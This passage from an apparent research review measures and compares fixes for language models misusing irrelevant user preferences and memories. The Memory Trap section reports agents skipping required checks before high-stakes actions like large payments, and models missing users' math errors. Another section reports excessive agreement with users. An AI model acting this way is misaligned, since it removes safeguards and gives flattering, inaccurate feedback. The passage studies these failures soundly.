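| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 30.5 | 23.2 |

With simple retrieval, the models did much worse on baiting questions than on fully irrelevant ones, but with the other systems they did badly on both. This may be because a condensed note such as "loves cooking" is easier to work into any reply than a passage from an old conversation.

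Human reviewers kept a question in the benchmark only if a reply written with memory seemed inappropriate compared with one written without it. These scores therefore don't show how often memory makes replies worse in everyday use.

Hu and colleagues also found that the systems retrieved many memories even for fully irrelevant questions, and that most of these memories had little similarity to the question. A minimum similarity score could block many of them. It would help less with baiting questions, where the retrieved memories were very similar to the question (about 80% on average for MemU).

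The models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the model's next calculation. Hu and colleagues see this imbalance as a likely cause of over-personalization. But a model would also have to attend to a memory to reject it, so high attention alone doesn't show that the memory influenced the reply.

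### How BenchPreS separates memory from judgment

Models also misuse preferences when no retrieval is involved, so better retrieval can't be the whole solution. In BenchPreS, Yoon and colleagues' benchmark of formal messages, the model receives the user's entire profile, about 152 items, with every message. Each user has five preferences: a role for the assistant, a format, a tone, a marker such as emojis, and a nickname. The benchmark tests each preference with 39 pairs of a recipient and a task, for a total of 1,950 cases across ten users.

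The models' errors came from how they used the preferences. A model might leave out a preference it failed to find in such a long profile, but when the researchers asked each of the ten models to list the user's preferences, all ten listed every one.

One model explained a user's rental history to a tenant screening company in the voice of a comedian, and another signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Misuse was consistently high for nicknames and markers among the five models compared by kind of preference.

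### Can the model tell that a preference does not apply?

In a September 2026 study, Jang and colleagues used the human labels from BenchPreS and from Feng and colleagues' RPEval to find out where the error arises. They separated three stages: knowing whether a preference applies, deciding whether to use it, and writing a reply that follows the decision.

To study the first stage, they used linear probes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

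probe score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the hidden state, and the researchers fit the weights **w** and the constant *b* to examples with known labels. If the probe then sorts new examples correctly, the hidden state contains information about the label in an easily readable form.

Jang and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each preference, recorded while the model was deciding which preferences applied. They then tested the same probe on hidden states recorded while the model was preparing to write a reply. In the middle and later layers, the probe scored a relevant preference higher than an irrelevant one in 80% to 100% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When they shuffled the labels before training, the result fell to about 50%. The hidden states evidently still encode which preferences apply when the model has to write.

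The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. Even when the probe classified a preference as irrelevant with high confidence, the model often used it. The probe may also have learned something simpler than relevance. Every message in BenchPreS is formal, so a probe could do fairly well by learning that humor rarely fits, without using information about the recipient. No identical preference appeared in both training and testing, but the probe could still have learned from similar ones.

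Jang and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a probe needs access to the hidden states. The four main models have between 8 and 31 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the probing on closed models such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, which also misuse preferences in BenchPreS. The large gap between choosing and writing in PairPref suggests that closed models may have a similar problem, but it doesn't show what happens inside them.

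### Deciding, answering, and doing both

The researchers next tested each model on the same cases under three conditions. In the first, the model only labeled each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". In the second, it only wrote the reply. In the third, it wrote the labels and then the reply. GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each reply reflected the preferences it should have left out. The table shows the results on BenchPreS.

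| Model | Deciding only: irrelevant preferences rejected | Answering only: leakage | Deciding, then answering: irrelevant preferences rejected | Deciding, then answering: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 9.33 | 19% | 8.62 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 9.04 | 66% | 6.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 | 77% | 3.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 9.44 | 90% | 1.83 |

Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the irrelevant preferences when it only had to decide whether they applied, yet its replies scored 9.44 for leakage when it only had to answer. The model can reject nearly all of these preferences but doesn't apply that ability when it writes. The score of 9.44 doesn't mean that it used 94% of them, because the judge gave one score to the whole reply. A letter full of jokes might score high even if it left out the user's nickname.

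When the models decided whether a preference applied before answering, Jang and colleagues could check whether each error came from a wrong decision or from a reply that contradicted a correct one. Across four models and three sets of cases, replies that followed a wrong decision were the more common error in 11 of the 12 combinations. The researchers conclude that the models fail mainly in deciding whether a preference applies.

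The explanation that models misjudge relevance when they also have to answer fits Ministral-3-8B well. The model rejected 84% of irrelevant preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to answer, and its replies followed the wrong decisions. The explanation fits Gemma less well. When Gemma had to write down its decisions, it still rejected 90% of irrelevant preferences, and its leakage score fell from 9.44 to 1.83. Its wrong decisions are too rare to explain the higher score. When Gemma only has to answer, it may never judge each preference separately. The prompt may also have contributed to the drop, since only the one that asked for decisions told the model to ignore preferences it had marked as irrelevant.

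A lack of reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause. GPT-OSS-20B's leakage on BenchPreS was almost the same at its lowest reasoning setting (8.04) as at its highest (8.06). Yoon and colleagues also compared two pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they reasoned before replying. The reasoning versions used more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences.

### Sensitivity and bias

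A model that uses too many irrelevant preferences may have become worse at telling them from relevant ones, or it may have become more likely to use preferences of both kinds. In signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgments, the ability to tell the two kinds apart is called sensitivity, and the overall tendency to use preferences is called bias.

Jang and colleagues measured both with a score taken from the probabilities the model gives to the two labels:

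*s* = ln *P*(Apply) − ln *P*(Suppress)

The model uses a preference if *s* is above zero. The table gives an invented example with three relevant and three irrelevant preferences.

| | Scores of relevant preferences | Scores of irrelevant preferences | Relevant used | Irrelevant used | Selectivity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3, 2, 1 | −1, −2, −3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 100 | 9/9 |
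| More bias | 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 33 | 9/9 |
| Less sensitivity | 2, 0.5, −1 | 1, −0.5, −2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33 | 6/9 |

Sensitivity here is the share of pairs in which the relevant preference scores higher than the irrelevant one. In the second row, every score has risen by 2.5. The model uses two irrelevant preferences, but every relevant preference still scores higher than every irrelevant one. In the third row, the scores of relevant and irrelevant preferences overlap, so no cutoff would separate the two groups. Selectivity falls to 33 points in both rows, so we can't tell from selectivity alone whether bias has increased or sensitivity has decreased.

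To find out which change occurs in real models, the researchers compared three prompts with identical instructions for labeling the preferences. The first contained only those instructions, the second also told the model to write "Task completed." afterwards, and the third told it to write a reply to the user afterwards. The researchers read the scores before the model wrote any reply, so only the instruction to write one could have affected the scores. They also filled in the correct labels for earlier preferences in the list so that one mistake would not cause another.

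The table shows the results on BenchPreS. The shift is the average of the change for relevant preferences and the change for irrelevant ones.

| Model | Shift when the prompt asks for a reply | Shift when it asks for "Task completed." | Change in sensitivity when it asks for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | +3.03 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +2.44 | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.26 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
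| Gemma-4-31B | +5.17 | −0.47 | −0.04 |

Asking for a reply moved every model toward using preferences, while asking for a fixed sentence had little effect. A shift of 1.26 multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 3.5 (*e*^1.26), and a shift of 5.17 multiplies them by about 175. Even a shift of 5.17 changes the label only if the score was close enough to zero. On RPEval the shifts were smaller, between 0.30 and 1.45, but all in the same direction.

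Sensitivity changed much less. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data, the change was within the margin the researchers had set for noise. However, nine of the 12 changes were decreases and some margins were wide (up to 0.12), so a small loss of sensitivity may accompany the bias.

The wording of the request also matters. A simpler request for a reply, without the words "Apply" and "Suppress", reduced Ministral-3-14B's average shift from 1.51 to 0.89. Asking the model to do a sum instead produced a shift of 0.47, so some of the effect may come from having any substantial second task. Even with the simpler request, the model's use of irrelevant preferences on BenchPreS rose from 21% to 45%, and its use of relevant ones rose by 26 points. Its selectivity hardly changed because it had become more likely to use preferences of both kinds.

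Lowering the scores by the measured shift reduced leakage in most cases, which supports the claim that the bias helps cause leakage. The study doesn't establish where the bias comes from. Yoon and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for following preferences without teaching them when not to.

### Do models simply repeat words from the prompt?

A rival explanation is that mentioning a preference makes its words more likely to appear in the answer, without any decision by the model to use it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, after the sentence "Japan is in Asia", a model becomes more likely to complete "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Asia". Such wrong words usually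 start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the earlier mention can raise it by a factor of 10 to 100.

Feng and colleagues apply this explanation to preferences. In their example, a user asks for gift ideas for a cat, and the prompt includes an irrelevant preference with words such as "reunion" and "lively". The model gives these words a higher probability, and its suggestions shift toward a party. Similarly, the preference "I am vegan" could make a model more likely to mention plants when it defines natural language processing.

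Newer evidence suggests that larger models copy less from the prompt but are influenced more by its general theme. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much a sentence's probability rises after it has appeared in the prompt. In the Qwen3 family, the rise in average log-probability per token fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest, while the effect on a different statement that suited the question grew from 0.06 to 0.27. An irrelevant preference might therefore influence a large model's reply even if the reply uses none of the preference's words.

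Yoon and colleagues' results only partly fit the repetition account. A model that signs a letter "Rambo" is copying a word from the prompt. But when a model fills a letter with emojis because the user "prefers using emojis", it is acting on the meaning of the preference, which contains no emojis to copy.

Repetition also does not easily explain the shift that Jang and colleagues measured. The preferences were the same in all three prompts, yet the scores rose mainly when the prompt included a request for a reply. But those scores concern explicit labels, and a model that is only writing a reply may not make a labeling decision at all. Both explanations could be right, with the bias affecting which preferences a model uses and repetition affecting which words it writes.

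The table lists four tests that could help separate them. Jang and colleagues have already run the last one.

| Test | Prediction if repetition is the cause | Prediction if a biased decision is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Put the preference's words in a sentence that isn't about the user | The words still turn up in replies | The words rarely turn up |
| State the same preference in different words | The original words turn up less often | The model uses the preference as often as before |
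| Switch off the parts of the model that drive repetition | Misuse falls sharply | Misuse hardly changes |
| Ask for labels, with and without also asking for a reply | The labels stay the same | The model chooses "Apply" more often when it also has to reply |

The third test is possible because repetition seems to depend on a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Niu and colleagues greatly reduced repetition by switching off 3% to 10% of the heads. Liu and Chu found a smaller set, 2% to 4% of the heads, that worked across different kinds of facts. Switching these off cut repetition roughly in half and lowered accuracy on questions without added text by only 2.3 points on average.

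Both experiments used general facts, not preferences. A tester who tried this with preferences would also need to check relevant ones, since the same heads might help a model follow a preference that applies.

### Memories that become too broad

An assistant can also misuse a preference because it recorded more than the user meant. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write their own notes for later sessions. During a minor coding task, such as deleting an old file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agents often recorded this as a general rule. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction.

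In later sessions, the agents faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as sending a large payment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in less than 1% of cases when it had no memory, but in 66% to 81% when it had its own notes, depending on the type of task. One cause was that the instruction had been rewritten too broadly, but the agents also applied an accurately recorded request where it didn't belong. When they received the original conversation instead of a note, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases.

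Memory also made feedback less accurate. After a user had asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of the errors in the user's mathematics when it had its memory notes and 22% when it didn't. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models and designed the high-stakes tasks to reveal harm, so the rates don't predict how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

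## What reduces these errors without making the model ignore the user?

The simplest way to stop an assistant from misusing preferences is to give it fewer of them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on PersistBench, a benchmark of harmful and helpful memories by Pulipaka and colleagues. They gave seven models only the memories similar enough to the question. Memories from one part of a user's life then affected unrelated replies in 24.4% of the cases designed to provoke this, down from 56.2%. But the models failed to use helpful memories in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%.

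A repair should be measured by how much harm it prevents when preferences don't apply and how much preference following it keeps when they do. The similarity filter does well at preventing harm but very badly at keeping preference following.

Hannoon and colleagues had more success when they kept every memory but sorted them under headings such as health, finance and education. A language model did the sorting and could add new headings, such as family. Leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points on average, and failures to use helpful memories fell slightly, to 20.7%. With eleven fixed headings, leakage fell by 5.7 points, but those failures rose to 24.4%. Headings probably help less with related but inapplicable preferences, since a taste for rhythmic music and a request for sleep sounds would fall under the same heading. Sorting also hardly reduced the models' tendency to agree with a user's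 stored beliefs.

### Stricter instructions

A stricter instruction can reduce these errors without extra model calls. In PairPref, Lu and colleagues told models that a user's preference can be true without applying to the request. When choosing between replies, all eight models then misused preferences less, but seven also made less use of preferences that did apply. Selectivity rose by 1 to 13 points for six models and fell by less than a point for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

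The instruction helped less with written replies, which Lu and colleagues tested with five models. GPT-6 Astra improved most, going from 17.9% to 26.8% of pairs in which it handled both situations correctly. GLM-5.3 rose from 5.7% to 10.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 2.5 points, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse.

Instructions can also increase errors. Feng and colleagues collected cases in which a commercial assistant had misused preferences. With an ordinary prompt, the model handled every preference correctly in 48% of these cases, compared with only 13% when the prompt told it to judge whether each preference applied.

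Okite and colleagues found no prompt that consistently helped on PERG. Showing Mistral-7B three good replies lowered its breakage rate from 26.3% to 20.9% but raised its alignment failure rate from 12.4% to 33.8%. On TruthfulQA, having the models criticize and rewrite their replies lowered Mistral-7B's breakage rate from 20.5% to 11.7% but raised Llama3-8B's from 11.8% to 15.5%.

### Answering first and editing afterwards

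Okite and colleagues propose a fix, Pref-Aligner, that calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model answers the question without seeing any preferences. In the second, it receives the question, its answer and the preferences, and edits the answer only if a preference is relevant. It must not answer the question again. For the user who is vegan and prefers concise answers, the model would first write an ordinary definition of natural language processing, then shorten it without mentioning food.

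The table shows the results with one relevant preference, in percent, for ordinary prompting and then Pref-Aligner.

| Model | Breakage | Alignment failure | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 5.6 → 1.1 | 4.4 → 5.6 | 9.0 → 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8 → 3.7 | 3.2 → 3.6 | 12.6 → 6.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.8 → 12.5 | 7.6 → 7.0 | 20.9 → 18.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3 → 14.9 | 12.9 → 5.3 | 26.1 → 18.9 |
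| Mistral-7B | 26.3 → 30.9 | 12.4 → 4.2 | 33.8 → 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 → 2.4 | 7.2 → 26.1 | 20.5 → 27.4 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 → 5.2 | 19.5 → 87.4 | 34.6 → 88.9 |

The method worked best with Llama3-70B, whose breakage rate with irrelevant preferences fell from 5.5% to 1.2%. With a mix of relevant and irrelevant preferences, its alignment failure also fell, from 15.9% to 5.7%, so the editing step seems to pick out the relevant preference better than ordinary prompting does.

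For every 1,000 Qwen3-8B answers that were correct at baseline, Pref-Aligner preserved 140 that ordinary prompting would have broken, but 189 more replies failed to follow the preference. A test with only irrelevant preferences would miss these failures. Qwen3-8B's breakage rate on such preferences was 2.5%, the second lowest of the seven models, because a model that returns its first answer unchanged can't fail that test. Janus-7B is a more extreme case, as it rarely broke an answer but failed to follow the preference in 87.4% of replies.

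The paper's main results cover only the first four models in the table, all of which improved. Results for the other three are in an appendix. In some of Qwen3-8B's failures, the first answer may have already suited the user, since the judge looks for an adjustment. But the judge used the same criterion for every model, and five of the seven had an alignment failure rate of 7% or less.

Mistral-7B, by contrast, followed preferences better with Pref-Aligner but broke more answers. Its breakage rate was about 31% whether the preferences were relevant, irrelevant or mixed, so the rewriting itself seems to damage the answers.

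A lower breakage rate doesn't always mean higher accuracy. With ordinary prompting, Llama3-8B gained almost as many correct answers as it lost. With Pref-Aligner, it lost 125 of every 1,000 correct answers and gained only about 36, so its accuracy fell much further. A model that may only edit is unlikely to fix a wrong answer, but it can still introduce an error into a correct one. For Llama3-70B, the net loss was under 10 answers per 1,000 with either method.

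On the free-form mathematics problems in MATH, Pref-Aligner cut the same Llama3-8B model's breakage from 23.8% to 9.4% and its alignment failure from 46.6% to 7.6%. Unlike on PERG, the model had no net loss of accuracy.

### Inferring what the user meant

RP-Reasoner, by Feng and colleagues, asks how the user would have phrased the request if the preference had mattered. The model first lists possible intentions, such as wanting the preference ignored, wanting it taken into account, or wanting it to determine the reply. It then ranks them in two ways. The first ranking compares the actual request with the request a user would have made with each intention, and puts the closest match first. The second ranks the intentions by how plausible they are given the user's preferences alone. RP-Reasoner chooses the intention *i* with the lowest sum:

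*i*\* = arg min [rank by request(*i*) + rank by plausibility(*i*)]

Suppose the user who likes strong rhythms asks for something to help them sleep. The ranks and imagined requests below are invented to show the calculation.

| Possible intention | Request the user would have made | Rank by request | Rank by plausibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the preference | "What can I listen to so that I fall asleep?" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
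| Take it into account | "Suggest some sleep sounds, maybe a few with a beat." | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Let it determine the reply | "Find me tracks with a strong beat for bedtime." | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The model ignores the preference because a user who wanted a strong beat would probably have asked for one. The rule is fragile because it uses only the order of the intentions. If the first two intentions swapped places in the plausibility ranking, all three sums would be 4, and RP-Reasoner would choose at random.

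On RPEval requests with several preferences, 24% of replies written with RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly, versus 7% for the best other prompt in the same comparison. The average severity of errors fell from about 3.5 to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Feng and colleagues report that the method caused only a small increase in neglected preferences.

RP-Reasoner also reportedly resolved about 80% of the failures from the commercial assistant. It handled every preference correctly in 73% of those cases, and it handled 83% of the individual preferences correctly. But the ordinary prompt scored 48% and 55% on the same two measures, so RP-Reasoner doesn't account for the whole 80%.

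### Deciding before writing

A simpler approach is to have the model consider, before it replies, whether it needs the user's information. Wang and colleagues tested this in PRISK with five models that had both a user profile and memories. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding needless personal remarks rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100.

They also measured two less visible effects of personalization: narrowed advice, where the model leaves out useful options, and excessive agreement with the user. The table shows how much of the damage self-reflection undid, with 100% meaning that the score returned to its level without any user information.

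| Model | Needless remarks | Narrowed advice | Excessive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 16% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 93% | 12% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 29% | 38% |

Self-reflection may have done so little for narrowed advice because a model can leave out a remark about the user's job and still let the profile limit its suggestions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81% for excessive agreement partly because its target, the score it got without user information, was only 52.1 out of 100. The experiment didn't measure whether the models still followed relevant preferences, so some of the improvement may come from ignoring the profile altogether.

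Jang and colleagues measured both leakage and preference following when they moved the decision about which preferences to use into a separate call. The first call asks the model only to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". The second gives it those labels and asks for the reply. On BenchPreS, the four models' leakage scores fell from 9.0–9.5 when they only wrote a reply to 1.1–3.3 with the separate decision. Scores for following suitable preferences rose for three models and barely changed for Gemma-4-31B. On the RPEval data, leakage fell less, to 4.5–6.2, and no score for preference following fell by more than 0.1.

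Of the prompt-only fixes, this one has the best evidence of reducing misuse without reducing preference following. Neither benchmark checks answers against an answer key, though, so the evidence doesn't cover correctness.

PairPref offers some indirect support for deciding whether a preference should guide the reply before writing it, which Lu and colleagues suggest but did not test. They had a classifier judge separately whether a preference was relevant to the request and whether it should guide the reply. The classifier's selectivity on the second judgment was 62.7 points, compared with 1.5 to 14.0 points for the eight models when writing replies.

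### Changing scores inside the model

Jang and colleagues' other repair corrects the bias they measured, in which a request for a reply makes the model more likely to choose "Apply". They estimated the average shift *λ* on a fifth of the data and subtracted it from the score *s* for each preference:

corrected score = *s* − *λ*

The model labels a preference "Apply" only if the corrected score is above zero, then writes its reply in the same call. In the earlier invented example of bias, every score rose by 2.5, so subtracting 2.5 would restore every correct decision. If the scores of relevant and irrelevant preferences overlap, the correction also rejects some relevant ones.

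On RPEval's explicitly stated preferences, the correction raised the share of irrelevant ones that Ministral-3-8B rejected from 55% to 70%, and lowered the share of relevant ones it accepted from 66% to 63%. Its replies still scored slightly better on both leakage and preference following. Gemma-4-31B, whose bias on this data was small, didn't change. Averaged over the four models, the correction worked about as well here as the separate decision call, without the extra call.

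Factuality-preserving personalized steering (FPPS), from *When Personalization Misleads*, changes the model's hidden states instead. The researchers find the layer where the user's history most affects the probability of the correct answer. They then train a probe on that layer's hidden states, using cases where the history made a factual answer wrong and cases where it was needed for a personal answer. For each new question, the probe estimates the probability *p* that the history is interfering with a factual answer.

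FPPS has three versions. The hard version replaces the hidden state with the one the model would have had without the history whenever *p* reaches a set threshold. The soft version always keeps the history but adjusts its influence:

new state = **h** + *γ*(*p* − 0.5)**s**

Here **h** is the hidden state with the history, **s** points from typical states for personal questions toward typical states for factual ones, and *γ* sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment favors general knowledge when *p* is above 0.5 and the history when *p* is below 0.5. The mixed version uses the soft adjustment below the threshold and the hard replacement above it.

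On PFQABench, FPPS raised the average of factual and personal accuracy by more than 50% and reportedly preserved performance on personal questions. The benchmark has no factual questions where a user's preference about presentation is relevant. If a user who prefers concise answers asks for a definition, the hard version of FPPS might remove that preference along with the rest of the history. Testing FPPS on PERG's relevant preferences would show whether it does.

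### Costs compared

Each row of the table shows the change from the usual method to the repair. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the repairs.

| Repair and test case | Harm | Preference following | Extra model calls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter, seven models | Leakage 56.2% → 24.4% | Helpful memories missed: 23.3% → 71.3% | None, but needs a similarity model | Memory store |
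| Memories under flexible headings, seven models | Leakage 8.8 points lower | Helpful memories missed: 23.3% → 20.7% | One to sort the memories | Memory store |
| Stricter prompt, Claude Opus 5 choosing | Misuse 11.5% → 3.6% | Appropriate use 76.4% → 67.6% | None | Prompt |
| Pref-Aligner, Llama3-70B | Breakage, irrelevant preferences: 5.5% → 1.2% | Alignment failure 4.4% → 5.6% | One | Prompt |
| Pref-Aligner, Qwen3-8B | Breakage, relevant preferences: 16.4% → 2.4% | Alignment failure 7.2% → 26.1% | One | Prompt |
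| RP-Reasoner, RPEval | Error severity 3.5 → 2.5 out of 5 | Slightly more preferences neglected | Several reasoning steps | Prompt |
| Self-reflection, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Avoidance score 15.6 → 91.0 | Not measured | One reasoning step | Prompt |
| Separate decision, Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS | Leakage score 9.3 → 2.7 | Following score 7.1 → 8.3 | One | Prompt |
| Score correction, Ministral-3-8B on RPEval | Irrelevant preferences rejected: 55% → 70% | Relevant preferences accepted: 66% → 63% | None | Label probabilities and labeled examples |
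| FPPS, three small models | Average of factual and personal accuracy more than 50% higher | Preserved, according to the paper | A second pass without the history for the hard version | Hidden states and a trained probe |

A developer using a closed model through a commercial service can try any repair that needs only prompts or control of the memory store. An extra call for every reply adds cost and delay, whereas the headings need updating only when the memories change. FPPS requires a model whose hidden states the developer can read and change. Both FPPS and the score correction also need new labeled examples and measurements whenever the developer switches models.
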